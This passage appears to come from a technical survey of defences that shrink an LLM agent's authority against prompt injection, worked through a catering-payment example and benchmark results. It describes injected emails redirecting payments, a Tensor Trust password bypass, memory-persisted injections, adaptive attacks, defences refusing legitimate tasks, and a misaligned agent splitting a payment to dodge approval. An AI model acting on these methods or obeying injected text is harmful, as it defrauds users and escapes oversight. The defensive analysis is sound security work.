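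If Alice approves the tool, an injection can use up her approval before the agent sends her reply. The model follows instructions in the stranger's email and sends the private data to the attacker. The monitor then blocks Alice's reply because the approval has already been used.

If Alice approves the exact call, the monitor stores the approved text and allows only a message identical to it. An attempt to send the private data fails and leaves the approval in place. If the injected call is identical to the approved one, it sends Alice's reply slightly early, and the monitor blocks the second copy. Dongol proves that every approved reply eventually goes out and nothing else does, whatever messages the injected instructions specify. The proof requires that the model doesn't keep following injected instructions forever.

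Exact approval still leaks a little information through timing. If the private data matches Alice's reply, the injected call goes out one step early, and an attacker who can measure the timing learns that the two match. This could matter for a guessable secret such as a short code, but it matters little for a catering bill.

In *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, Dongol extends the result from leaks to unauthorised actions. Approving a tool doesn't prevent these either, but approving the exact call does, under the same condition on the model.

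Suppose a fence removes the office agent's payment permission at step 4, and the office worker restores it at step 15. The model then follows the instructions in the attacker's email before it pays the caterer.

| What the worker approves | Transfer of 4,000 euros to the attacker | Payment of 800 euros to the caterer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The next payment | Allowed | Refused, because the approval is spent |
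| Exactly 800 euros to the caterer's account | Refused | Allowed |

Exact approval works only if the person sees the real call. The prompt should show the account and amount that the monitor will enforce, since a hijacked model could describe any transfer as "pay the catering invoice". The approval must also arrive through a channel the attacker can't write to. One of Dongol's agents treats a repeated email as confirmation, which lets an attacker confirm their own request. The approval must expire after that one call, whereas some coding agents turn it into a reusable rule.

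### Approval fatigue

An approval for one exact payment can't be used for another, but a person can still approve a bad payment. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most dangerous commands, especially after many earlier prompts. Trident stopped every attack only when the user rejected the harmful requests.

Suppose the company pays 200 invoices a week and the worker approves each payment separately. If one of the later requests is fraudulent and the worker is as inattentive as the testers were after 50 prompts, the worker has about a 95% chance of approving it. The real chance may be lower, because an account and an amount are easier to check than a computer command. But a forged invoice from a familiar supplier can look normal.

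Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, propose software that learns a user's preferences and makes routine decisions for that user. They asked 205 participants whether an AI assistant should share various kinds of personal data in different situations. They then built a system that predicts such choices from a person's earlier answers and those of similar people. Its predictions were correct 85.1% of the time overall, and high-confidence predictions were correct 94.4% of the time.

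An accuracy of 85.1% means about 15 wrong decisions in every 100, counting both wrongful refusals and wrongful permissions. A wrongful refusal leads to a prompt or a delay for the user, but a wrongful payment could cost thousands of euros. The system also predicts what the user would choose, which may not be safe. Wu and colleagues found that participants often granted too much or too little access, and a system that learns from those choices can copy the mistakes. Sharing a postcode is a much smaller decision than paying an invoice, so the results are weak evidence of how well the system would handle payments.

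Asking less often seems more promising. The monitor could check the account against the vendor list and the amount against the purchase order, and ask the worker only when something doesn't match. If that happens for five invoices out of 200, it's reasonable to expect the worker to read all five requests.

### Re-labelling data after a check

Trusted software, rather than a person, can check a piece of untrusted data and relabel it as trusted, which security researchers call endorsement. In the catering task, the software could take the vendor's name from the invoice, find it in the company's records and mark the matching entry as safe to use in a payment.

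Dongol gives a precise condition for a filter that makes untrusted text safe to show to the model. Write σ(v) for what the filter returns when it receives the text v, and parse(σ(v)) for the instruction that the model finds in the result. The condition is

parse(σ(v)) = none, for every text v.

If injections have no effect on what the agent does, Dongol's protection against leaks holds for every plan and every monitor. The agent then wouldn't need to lose permissions to guard against injected instructions.

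The condition is hard to meet, and meeting it depends on the model as much as on the filter. A model that treated every number as a command would make any filter useless. In practice, restricting the format is the most convincing approach, because an amount in euros or a choice from a list of three vendors leaves little room for an instruction. Training a model to ignore instructions in data might also satisfy the condition, but there is no proof that it does.

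A free-text summary is much harder to trust. Zha and Wang built a system that optimises malicious text so that it still works after being summarised or paraphrased. A summary of an attacker's email can therefore still be an attack, even if it repeats none of the original wording.

The check should also be ordinary code wherever possible. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* takes an example from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players write prompts to protect an account with a secret access code, and a model decides whether a visitor has entered the right one. One visitor entered the words "correct password" in square brackets and opened 43 accounts, which used 36 different access codes. The paper selected these cases to show that the weakness exists, so they don't show how common it is.

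Dongol then considers a support desk where a model decides whether a customer's email contains the right name and postcode. An attacker can write "you have verified me", and the model may accept it. To fix this, the model copies the name and postcode from the email, and ordinary code compares them with the customer's record. The attacker can still influence what the model copies, but can't pass without supplying the right details.

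Removing instructions doesn't make the data true, so the company would still need to compare the amount on the invoice with an order or a quotation from another source.

The software should also limit what it re-labels. In the catering task, it should mark only the vendor's entry and the amount as trusted, then allow one payment that uses them. If it marked the agent's whole context as trusted because the invoice had passed the check, the attacker's email from step 10 would become trusted too. The agent would then regain its full payment permission while it could still follow the injection.

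### Stale and fresh sessions

Starting a new session avoids having to judge the old context. The software deletes everything the model has read, then restores the model's permissions and begins again. The order of these steps matters, as Dongol shows with two versions of an agent that repeats the same job.

The first version, called Stale Loop, works as follows:

1. The agent reads the day's confidential report. Because the report comes from a trusted source, the monitor grants the tools for posting to Alice's private workspace and for sending messages outside.
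2. The agent posts the report to the workspace.
3. It reads an email from a stranger, and the monitor revokes both tools.
4. It shows Alice the email and returns to the first step.

An injection in the email does no harm in the first round, because the sending tool is gone by the time the model reads it. In the second round, the new report brings the tool back while the old email is still in the context. The model can then obey the injection and send the new report to the attacker.

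Receiving trusted data is not evidence that an agent is trustworthy again. Reading a reliable report doesn't remove an unreliable email the agent has already read, just as rereading the vendor list didn't restore the office agent's integrity level under Biba's rule.

The repaired version, Session Loop, starts each round with a new session, which empties the context and grants the tools. The report no longer affects permissions. The sending tool is therefore unavailable whenever the context contains untrusted text. Dongol proves that this loop protects the user's data for as long as it runs, again provided that the model doesn't obey injections forever.

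The company could split the office agent's catering task into two sessions. The first, which has no permission to make payments, reads the emails and returns the vendor and the amount. The second starts with an empty context, receives those two values, looks up the account in the vendor list and pays. It never receives the attacker's email, so it can't follow the instruction to transfer 4,000 euros.

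How safe this is depends on what passes between the sessions. If the first session hands over a page of notes, the notes can carry an injection. Even if it hands over only an approved vendor and an amount, a hijacked first session can still choose the wrong vendor or inflate the amount. The handover therefore needs the same checks as re-labelling, and a limit on the amount.

Summarising an old context to make room doesn't create a fresh session either. A model that has read the untrusted text writes the summary, and the agent reads that summary in its next step. If the monitor restores permissions at that point, it recreates the stale loop.

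### Carry-over through memory

Dongol's proof assumes that a new session removes everything the model retains from untrusted text, including material outside the visible context. Many agents carry notes, task lists and summaries from one session to the next. If one of these contains an injection, the new session can have both the injection and the restored permissions.

Zha and Wang searched the code of three agent frameworks for stored items, such as files, that could carry an attack into a later session. They found 31, and the agent could change all of them with its normal permissions. The frameworks loaded 26 of them into the part of the context where the user's requests appear, and models obeyed attacks there more often than attacks in the system instructions. Some frameworks read their task files on a schedule, so an attack can resume without the user doing anything.

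One of their defences lets an agent add fixed-format entries to trusted memory, but not free-form summaries. An office agent could then remember that the company has paid invoice 417, but it couldn't save a paragraph of advice from an email as a rule for future tasks.

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) studies a case much like the catering task. On Monday, a user asks an agent to find an invoice and save its details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and a hidden instruction. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed the day before. The stored instruction could change the agent's plan, and the account number could redirect the payment even if the plan is correct.

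Their system, SPA, deals with both problems:

1. It makes a complete plan for each request before any tool runs, and it doesn't revise the plan afterwards.
2. It saves the results of each request together with labels showing how trustworthy and how confidential they are.
3. When it plans a later request, the planning model sees a description of each saved item but not its contents.
4. If the plan uses a saved item, the software retrieves the contents with the original label and applies the usual restrictions.

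Tuesday's planning model can therefore receive the fact that an invoice exists without the hidden instruction. The account number remains untrusted overnight, so the system blocks its use in a payment that requires a trusted account.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on a version of AgentDojo that spreads tasks over several requests. One standard attack succeeded in 0.2% of cases. However, turning on the label checks reduced utility from 62.5% to 35.3%, mainly because many legitimate tasks also require acting on outside information. Agents still found and reused saved results in 89.9% of cases where they were available, so the loss came mostly from the labels restricting what agents could do.

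If the office agent worked this way, it could read the caterer's invoice on Monday and still have a record on Tuesday that the bill was unpaid. But it couldn't send money to the account number it had saved from the email. To finish the task, it would have to use the account in the company's vendor list or ask the worker to approve that exact payment.

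## What shrinking authority costs in completed tasks

SPA's label checks cut completed tasks almost in half, while AgentCap's tests showed losses of only 2 to 7 percentage points. Much of the gap comes from how strict the rules are and what the tasks require. Withdrawing a permission the agent no longer needs doesn't stop it from completing the task, so losses depend first on whether the agent must take a consequential action after reading untrusted content. If it must, they also depend on whether that content determines which action to take or only fills in the details of an action the user has already chosen.

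### Tasks by order of reading and acting

| What the task requires | Example | Result of a fence at the first untrusted reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No consequential action after the reading | Fetch sales figures from a database, then search the web for comparable companies | The agent finishes |
| An action that only passes the content along | Forward the three latest emails to a colleague on Slack | The fence blocks the message, although the agent never needed to read the emails |
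| An action whose details come from the content | Pay the bill in a named file | The fence blocks the payment |
| An action that the content chooses | Do everything on the to-do list at a web address | The fence blocks the work, and nobody can list the right permissions in advance |

Some tasks fall between the last two rows, such as creating a calendar event only if an email asks for a meeting. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this example and says the deepest open problem in its area is which of these tasks can be secured.

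Changing the order of the steps can sometimes keep a task from being blocked. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's rule allows an action only if everyone whose text influenced it has permission to take it. Suppose Ava has permission to take an action and Ben doesn't. The rule blocks Ava's action if the agent reads Ben's document first, but allows it if the agent acts before reading the document. The office agent can't reorder its steps this way because it has to find the invoice before paying it.

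Costa and colleagues counted how common each kind of task is in AgentDojo. They call a task data independent if the same sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the data is, with placeholders for text the main model doesn't see. By their percentages, 26 of the 97 tasks need no model to read the untrusted text, 51 need a separate model to read it, and 20 have a plan that depends on the content. The last group includes 5% of the office workspace tasks, compared with about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks.

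*AutoDojo* sorts tasks by how much the user's request leaves open. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the request specifies everything in 4 cases, leaves details open in 11 and leaves the action open in 1. In AgentDyn's 20 GitHub tasks, the counts are 7, 8 and 5. Researchers wrote these tasks for testing, so the counts are a poor guide to the mix in a real office.

### What FIDES's policies blocked

Costa and colleagues also tested an ordinary agent loop with label checks turned on. Once that agent has read something untrusted, it can't make payments, change passwords or invite users, so this test comes closest to measuring how much such restrictions reduce task completion. The table shows task completion without any attack. The first three result columns are for GPT-4o.

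| Suite | Tasks whose content determines the plan | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks on | FIDES, checks on | FIDES with o1, checks on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workspace | 5.0% | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 42.9% | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 54.3% |

The checks cut the ordinary agent's completion rate, weighted by the number of tasks, from about 82% to 41%. FIDES, which hides untrusted text from the main model, raised it to 52%, or 62% with the stronger reasoning model o1. A strict limit on the agent's authority might reduce completion further, because these checks still let the agent send a message if its readers were entitled to the contents. Because of that exception, the ordinary agent completed as many travel tasks with the checks as without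 them.

FIDES would complete about 56% of banking tasks and 57% of Slack tasks if it failed only those whose content determines the plan. With o1, it already matched or came close to these rates, so a better model could add little under the same rules. The same calculation gives 95% for the workspace suite and 90% for the travel suite. In those two suites, most of the shortfall came from models that mixed up placeholders or made unnecessary calls.

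Most of the refusals in banking were intended. One task asks the agent to read a landlord's notices and follow the instructions precisely, and another asks it to update the user's address from a file. Both require the agent to change something important after reading a file that an attacker could have altered.

Some tasks were completed by luck. In one, the user wants a new password if any transaction looks suspicious. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions but showed the amounts, and the model flagged a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without reading the descriptions. The checks were also lenient, testing whether the decision to pay was trusted but not whether the account number was, so a forged invoice could have passed.

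Girrens and Wang also check the details, and their agent's completion rate on ordinary AgentDojo tasks fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. They used GPT-5.4-nano, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable, but the stricter checks probably explain part of the larger loss.

*Trident*'s benchmark, ReplanInject, shows the effect of task type more clearly. In 18 of its 45 tasks, the content decides which actions to take. Trident completed only 22.0% to 41.4% of the runs under attack on those tasks, depending on the model. On the other 27 tasks, it completed 89.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers read 48 failed runs and found that the planner had picked the wrong record, value or tool in 27 of them, and had needed text that Trident had hidden in only one. This suggests that stronger models could recover some of the loss without weakening the rules.

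### Refusals under separation of duties

Separation of duties means that whoever proposes a sensitive operation can't also approve it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applied this to agents that run commands on a computer. A planner drafts each action, a policy gate approves or rejects it, an executor runs only approved actions, and an auditor reviews the log. Each approval covers the exact bytes that will run and can be used only once.

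The 313 test cases include 54 legitimate operations and 117 working attempts to disguise a forbidden one, for instance by writing a file path in an unusual form.

| Configuration | Disguised operations that ran | Legitimate operations refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct execution | 98.3% | 0 of 54 |
| Gate that matches command text | 43.6% | 0 of 54 |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0 of 54 |
| All four roles and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 6 of 54 |

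The gate refused no legitimate work. The sandbox refused six of the 54 legitimate cases (11.1%), which Jing attributes to a mismatch between the gate, which allowed work in the temporary folder, and the sandbox, which allowed writing only in the session's working directory. Aligning the two rules might prevent many of these refusals. With only 54 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 22%. The first count was 11 refusals, but five of those were errors in Jing's model of the sandbox.

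The 11.1% refusal rate leaves out interruptions, because Jing counted an operation as having run when the gate asked for a person's approval. The rate is also per operation, and a task usually needs several. If refusals were independent, a task with ten such operations would have a 69% chance of being refused at least once. In practice refusals would cluster in certain tasks, since an agent that works only in the permitted folder would have no refusals.

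Jing also tried simply telling three models to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. The models held up at most 1 of 30 legitimate operations, but let through 90% to 100% of the disguised dangerous ones. A safeguard can therefore leave legitimate tasks almost unaffected because it rarely intervenes at all.

### Evidence from longer work

Most of this evidence comes from short benchmarks. AgentDojo runs average about three steps, and a ReplanInject run with Trident takes 34 seconds on GPT-4.1 and 96 seconds on Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of these results comes from an agent that works for a day on a codebase or an inbox.

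Some 2026 studies come closer to such work. *Flowsh* (2026) extends label tracking to the commands an agent runs in a shell, and tests it on knowledge tasks and Terminal-Bench. It notes that blocking violations without a way to ask for approval can keep agents from finishing harmless work. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) hides the parts of a web page that strangers may have written. An agent can filter a shop's listings for pink shirts without those parts, but it needs a separate model to read the reviews.

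*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller drop in completed tasks. Its system, SEAgent, labels each tool and tracks information from one call to the next. Depending on its rules, it blocks a call, allows it or asks the user. It completed about as many tasks as an undefended agent. However, a rule that rarely applies to a benchmark's tasks will rarely stop the agent from completing them, so the result may not carry over to work in which strangers' text often leads to payments or messages.

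Shrinking an agent's authority will probably block longer jobs more often. They give the agent more chances to read something untrusted and then act, and one refused step can hold up everything after it. *Trident* cites three benchmarks, including AgentDyn, in which the agent's plan depends on what it finds along the way. Most defences tested on them either missed the attacks or blocked the tasks.

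### Costs that completion rates miss

An agent that loses a permission may finish the task differently. If the office agent only reports the bill for the worker to pay, it still saves the worker most of the effort, but a benchmark that checks whether the money moved would score the task as a failure. A benchmark can also pass an agent that does nothing, as in one AgentDojo task where the user asks the agent to pay a bill "like last month" without giving enough information to do so.

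Extra model calls make runs slower and more expensive. With GPT-4.1, an AgentDojo run cost about 1 cent without a defence and 12 cents with Trident. The planner's own calls took up most of Trident's running time. The model that reads untrusted text took about 20% and writing the policy about 16%, while the monitor and the tools together took under 6% on ReplanInject. Monitors can still become slow if they search a growing log. In Jing's system, finding a recent approval among 50,000 entries took 164 milliseconds, which fell to under one millisecond after a change in how the program read the log.

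Interruptions should be measured separately, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) proposes measuring both the total number of times a person had to step in on completed tasks and the share of tasks the agent completes with at most k interventions. The second measure can reverse the ranking of two systems. On ReplanInject under attack, FIDES with Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 75.2% of tasks when a user approved everything it asked for, and Trident completed 64.4%. With at most one approval per task, FIDES completed 54.7% and Trident 57.3%.

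Someone also has to write the policies, and *Flowsh* warns that complex sets of rules are hard to configure correctly. To test how much its handwritten policies contributed, *Trident* replaced them with generic ones that allowed all reading but required the task policy or an approval to permit each change. With GPT-4.1, completion under attack fell only from 54.2% to 52.5%, and approval requests rose from 0.91 to 1.07 per run. Generic rules may be a sensible start for a company with simple needs, although the handwritten ones also limit what a careless user can approve.

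### Fixing the plan and the recipients first

If the agent settles its plan before it reads any untrusted text, that text can't add actions to the plan. For example, if the user asks for one message to Jane, the software would refuse to send a message to anyone else.

In Girrens and Wang's tests, only 4 of 949 attacks succeeded against a fixed plan with no label checks. Turning on the checks stopped those four but lowered the task completion rate by 24 percentage points. The tests are weak evidence of the checks' value, though, because the attacks consisted of instructions, which a fixed plan ignores. They hardly covered cases where the plan is right but an account number is forged, which is where the checks matter most.

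An agent that follows a fixed plan can't adapt. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested fixed plans on agents that operate a computer through its screen, and found them more workable than one might expect. The planner writes a single plan with branches for what the screen might show. When the request is vague, the planner has to cover many more possibilities, which lowers performance and raises the cost.

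### A separate model for untrusted text

FIDES and Trident both use a version of the dual-model pattern, which Simon Willison described in 2023. One model has the tools, and the other reads the untrusted text.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, turns the pattern into a program:

1. The first model writes code from the user's request before it reads any data.
2. An interpreter runs the code and calls the second model when it needs to extract something, such as an amount.
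3. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may receive it.
4. Before each tool call, it checks those records against a policy and refuses calls that break it.

*Trident* compared CaMeL with other systems on two models from 2025.

| System | AgentDojo without attack, GPT-4.1 | AgentDojo without attack, Sonnet 4.5 | ReplanInject under attack, GPT-4.1 | ReplanInject under attack, Sonnet 4.5 |
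| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 82.5% | 86.6% | 20.2% | 58.9% |
| CaMeL | 42.3% | 46.4% | 9.8% | 8.8% |
| FIDES, no approvals | 25.8% | 38.1% | 5.1% | 3.3% |
| FIDES, every request approved | 50.5% | 84.5% | 36.6% | 75.2% |
| Trident, every request approved | 68.0% | 79.4% | 54.2% | 64.4% |

No attack on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed few tasks in which the next step depends on content the agent reads. It finished 116 of 1,215 ReplanInject runs with GPT-4.1. In 574 runs its policy refused a call that contained nothing from the attacker, and in another 377 the second model failed to extract what the program needed. ReplanInject comes from the developers of a competing system. FIDES also did much worse on it than in its own developers' tests, perhaps partly because the model and the implementation were different. *AutoDojo* found a similar pattern for CaMeL, which was the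 most effective of the ten defences tested and reduced task completion the most on four of five models.

FIDES and Trident reduce this loss by allowing short, fixed answers, but an attacker can still use this small channel to turn a "no" into a "yes".

An answer can fit a fixed format and still be false. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) includes 78 tasks in which the attacker supplies a false value of the right type. In one group, a user wants to install an editor plug-in, but the top answer on Reddit links to a malicious copy, and fake replies vouch for it. A reader asked for a link can return the malicious one, and it will fit the format.

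### Splitting the job and checking the values

Splitting the catering task into a reading session and a paying session is simpler than running a special interpreter, but the paying session can't go back to the emails if something is missing from the handover. Dividing the work too finely can also make the agent fail more often. IsolateGPT gives each tool its own model and uses a central model to coordinate them. In Ji and colleagues' tests, it lowered task success by up to 34% and wrongly flagged up to 20% of harmless cases in tasks that used several tools.

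Ordinary code can then check the values that cross over. ROPE applies a similar idea inside a single agent, allowing a sensitive detail only if it traces back to the user. In *AutoDojo*'s tests, ROPE lowered the task completion rate by at most 7 percentage points, about the same as Progent. DRIFT, which restricts the agent to a planned course of action and uses a model to spot conflicting instructions, lowered it by 18 points with GPT-4o-mini and 25 with Claude Haiku 4.5. PIGuard and ProtectAI, which filter the input text and leave permissions alone, cut completion by a quarter to a half, so filtering doesn't necessarily preserve more completed tasks than restricting permissions.

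Checks in code can't be more reliable than the records they use. Somebody has to keep the vendor list up to date, and the first invoice from a new supplier will fail the check.

A refusal is less likely to keep a task from being completed if the agent learns what to do next. In *APPA* (2026), the monitor works out which registered steps would make a blocked call acceptable. For the office agent, that might mean looking up the vendor in the company's records before trying the payment again. But someone has to register those steps in advance.

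### The catering task under four regimes

The catering request specifies the action (one payment) but leaves the details to an email. The table covers the case where the caterer is on the vendor list and the model reading the attacker's email obeys it.

| Regime | Is the 800-euro bill paid? | Does the 4,000-euro transfer to the attacker succeed? | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No shrinking | Yes | Yes | None until an attack |
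| Fence on payments at the first email | No, the worker has to pay it | No | The worker's time on every invoice |
| Payee list enforced by the monitor | Yes | No | Keeping the list up to date |
| Separate reader, with the account taken from company records | Yes, if the reader extracts the details correctly | No | The list, extra model calls and some reading errors |

The payee list gives the most protection for the work it takes. It blocks payments to the attacker's account without restricting the rest of the task. But a hijacked agent could still pay the caterer twice or forward a fake bill to the accounts department's agent. A separate reader prevents both if it returns only a vendor from the list and an amount, because the model that holds the tools then never receives the attacker's instruction. Both regimes still need a spending limit.

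At 200 invoices a week, the extra model calls would be cheap. At Trident's AgentDojo prices with GPT-4.1, they would raise the agent's weekly cost from $2.40 to about $24, although longer tasks would cost more. With the fence, if the worker took two minutes to pay each invoice by hand, the payments would take more than six hours of the worker's time a week.

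## What it protects against in hijacked and misaligned agents

A fence, a payee list and a separate reader can each stop the 4,000-euro transfer in the catering task. That attack is fairly easy to stop because it needs a payment to an account the company has never used. An attacker who knows the rules would ask for something the agent is still allowed to do. If the agent itself is misaligned, there may be no stranger's text to trigger a rule.

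### From stopping injections to limiting authority

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt argue that a system around the model can't generally prevent prompt injection unless it also keeps the agent from reading untrusted text. Their system, Conflux, therefore aims instead to prevent privilege escalation. An action escalates privilege if anyone whose information influenced it lacks permission to take it, whether that information was an instruction, a lie or a genuine invoice.

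Write X for the set of people whose information has influenced the agent, and allowed(X) for the actions that every person in X may take. When the agent reads something by a new author, X grows into a larger set Y, and

X ⊆ Y implies allowed(Y) ⊆ allowed(X).

The agent's authority can therefore only stay the same or shrink as it reads. Unlike a simple fence, the rule depends on who wrote the text. The office agent can still pay after reading a note from a colleague who may also make payments, but not after reading the attacker's email. The caterer's honest invoice also stops it from paying, because the caterer has no right to move the company's money. In the catering task, then, the rule gives the same result as a fence on payments.

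Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that the rule prevents escalation if five conditions hold:

- Every consequential action goes through the monitor.
- The records identify everyone whose input influenced the model or the action.
- The software applies the rule correctly.
- The monitor checks current permissions again when the action takes place, and the action is the one it approved.
- The set of people who influenced the action is known and isn't empty.

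The second condition is probably the hardest to meet. An attacker who controls a mail relay could deliver the caterer's first invoice but hold back a later correction. Only the caterer would appear in the records, even though the attacker decided what the agent would read.

The proof also doesn't cover some kinds of harm. An attacker may already have permission for the action, as a dishonest employee in the accounts department would. Permission to make payments doesn't limit the amount or the recipient, which need separate rules. The proof doesn't cover messages either. The AgentDojo runs of Conflux so far involve only reading, so they don't show how well it blocks harmful actions.

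*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) applies a similar standard to groups of agents. An agent must be unable to exceed its delegated authority even if an attacker controls everything its model writes. In a simulation of 2,000 delegations with 8,100 possible actions, a hijacked worker agent could take all 8,100 if it shared its supervisor's credential, but 1.5 on average if its token covered only its own job. The 1.5 is the average size of a job in the simulation, so the size of the drop isn't very informative. It is more useful to know that the number doesn't grow as the company's systems do. A single action can still do harm if it is a payment. Dantuluri and Sundi both work for a company that sells access controls for agents.

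### What an attacker can still do

| Remaining attack | Example in the catering task | What could limit it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse a permission the agent still has | Forward a fake bill to the accounts department's agent | Revoking the mail permission too |
| Corrupt the text of an answer | Tell the worker that the caterer has a new account number | Checking the number against the vendor list |
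| Change the details of an allowed call | Raise the bill from 800 to 950 euros | Comparing the amount with an order |
| Write to a file that a later agent reads | Save a false rule about payments in the agent's notes | Marking files that contain untrusted text |
| Act before the trigger | Make the transfer at step 11, when the permission lasts until step 15 | Removing the permission before the first email |

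Corrupted answers matter more once an agent's actions are restricted. If the agent can't pay a bill, it reports the bill to the worker, who pays it, so the report becomes the attacker's best target. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* lists misleading text among the harms that remain even with a perfect action monitor. CaMeL's developers also explicitly excluded misleading text from the harms their system tries to prevent.

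The same survey points out that every defence of this kind depends on someone labelling sources correctly. If the office worker pastes a stranger's email into the request, the monitor will treat it as the worker's own words, and a fence won't react. FIDES treats any source a developer forgot to label as trusted.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that a prompt injection stored in an agent's memory can also take effect long after the agent reads the content that should have triggered a restriction.

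### Why two zeros can differ

An attack success rate of zero may only mean that nobody tried the attacks in the table. *The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) shows that two defences can reach zero for different reasons, even against the same attacks. The study compared two pairs of defences by giving an agent 30 malicious scenarios, each with 12 versions of the attack, and 20 harmless scenarios.

The first two defenses relied on the model to obey a prompt telling it to ignore instructions in outside content, and on a filter to look for suspicious keywords. The other two worked outside the model. A gate refused high-risk actions unless the platform had recorded the user's confirmation, and another check allowed actions only if their recipients and other details were approved.

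| Defence | Attack success rate | Harmless tasks completed | How often the model proposed the harmful action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33.3% | 20 of 20 | 49.2% |
| Prompt and keyword filter | 0% | 0 of 20 | 23.3% |
| Confirmation gate and check on details | 0% | 20 of 20 | 49.7% |

With the gate, the model still proposed the harmful action about half the time, and the monitor refused it. With the prompt, the model either didn't propose the action or left out details the tool needed, such as the recipient, so the prompt's result of zero depended on how one model happened to respond.

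Yin then let an attacker rewrite the injection over seven rounds, using the reason for each failure. The success rate against the keyword filter alone rose from 20% to 83.3%, while no attack succeeded against the prompt alone or the gate alone. By the end, the model was proposing the harmful action in 83.3% of cases with the gate and 36.7% with the prompt. With the prompt alone, a more obedient model could turn those proposals into successful attacks. The gate would have refused that model too, as long as the attacker couldn't forge a confirmation.

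The earlier zeros did not hold when Yin changed the test. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, 11 of 576 attacks got past the prompt-based pair and 3 got past the other pair, compared with 25 without a defence. The difference between the two pairs could be due to chance. In AgentDojo's other three environments, the other pair gave no clear benefit over having no defence, mainly because the legitimate recipients there were harder to list in advance.

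All three attacks that got through in banking changed the user's password. The gate compared recipients with an approved list, but a password change has no recipient, so the gate allowed it. In another task, the user wanted to pay a new landlord whose account number was the same one the attackers used. The approved list could not allow the rent payment without also letting the attacks through.

A fence on payments blocks them whatever the model proposes, which is a stronger guarantee than a zero attack success rate that depends on the model resisting attacks. It doesn't prevent misuse of other tools that the company forgot to revoke. A robust model can also make a weak defence look good. In *AutoDojo*'s tests, the standard attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3% of cases without any defence, so every defence tested on that model started from a success rate close to zero.

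### Attackers who adapt

Defences that try to recognise malicious text have done badly against attackers who adapt. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences that mostly worked inside the model or filtered its text. The reported attack success rates had mostly been near zero, but adaptive attacks raised them above 90% for most of the defences.

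Limits on permissions have so far held up better than filters. *AutoDojo* has a language model improve each injection over six rounds, telling it only how often the previous versions worked. On GPT-4o-mini, this raised the attack success rate against the filter PIGuard from 0% to 28.0%. The rate against DRIFT, which partly relies on a model's judgement, rose from 2.6% to 6.4%, and the rate against Progent was 7.7%. ROPE and CaMeL check where data came from, so rewording an injection shouldn't help against them if their policies are correct.

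The difference was largest when the user left the choice of action to outside content, such as by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. Improved attacks on these tasks succeeded 54.2% of the time against PIGuard. Their success rate never exceeded 11% against Progent, DRIFT or ROPE on any type of task. On many open-ended tasks, Progent and DRIFT grant only permission to read, so even a persuasive injection can do little.

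A smaller experiment in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* targeted Progent's weakest part, the language model that revises its policy. The injection presented the harmful action as a routine step that the user had already authorised. On the small model Qwen2.5-7B, standard attacks succeeded in 25.8% of cases without a defence and 4.2% with Progent. The adapted attack succeeded in only 2.6%, possibly because its milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey. Shrinking permissions does not block attacks that use only tools the policy already allows. The study did not test these attacks, and its researchers name them as the next experiment.

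*INFUSE (2026)*, a benchmark for agents that run commands, tested adaptations of Progent and CaMeL's central idea in a command shell and found no reduction in attacks beyond what chance could explain. The result applies only to those adaptations. One likely reason is that permission to run commands covers so many different actions that a monitor has to judge each command, which is much harder than withdrawing a payment tool.

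Better models haven't removed the need for such limits. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms (2026)* describes a group of agents that shared notes as they searched for injections and succeeded even against the most robust models in the study. Repeated attempts also help attackers. Against Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, one set of adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 4.7% of the time within one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63.0% within a hundred. Risk grew with exposure, but more slowly than it would have if the attempts were independent, in which case the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%.

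### How the triggers work against misaligned agents

The rules that respond to an attacker's text are the least suited to misalignment.

| Rule | Hijacked agent | Misaligned agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fence at the first untrusted reading | Can remove a tool before the attack arrives | May never take effect |
| Time or step limit | Helps if the attack is late or slow | Leaves the most authority at the start |
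| Trust score | Helps if the attack causes refused or unusual calls | Misses misconduct that looks normal |
| Harm budget | Limits the total damage | Limits the total damage |
| Ceiling set by the user | Holds if the monitor checks every action | Holds on the same condition |

Suppose the office worker saves the caterer's invoice in a company folder that only staff can edit. The agent never reads a stranger's text, so a fence doesn't remove its permission to make payments, and the agent can still split the catering bill to avoid needing a manager's approval. Conflux's rule would also allow both payments if everyone who wrote the files is allowed to make payments. When the invoice arrives by email, a fence blocks the split payments only because the agent has read a stranger's text, so it blocks an honest payment too.

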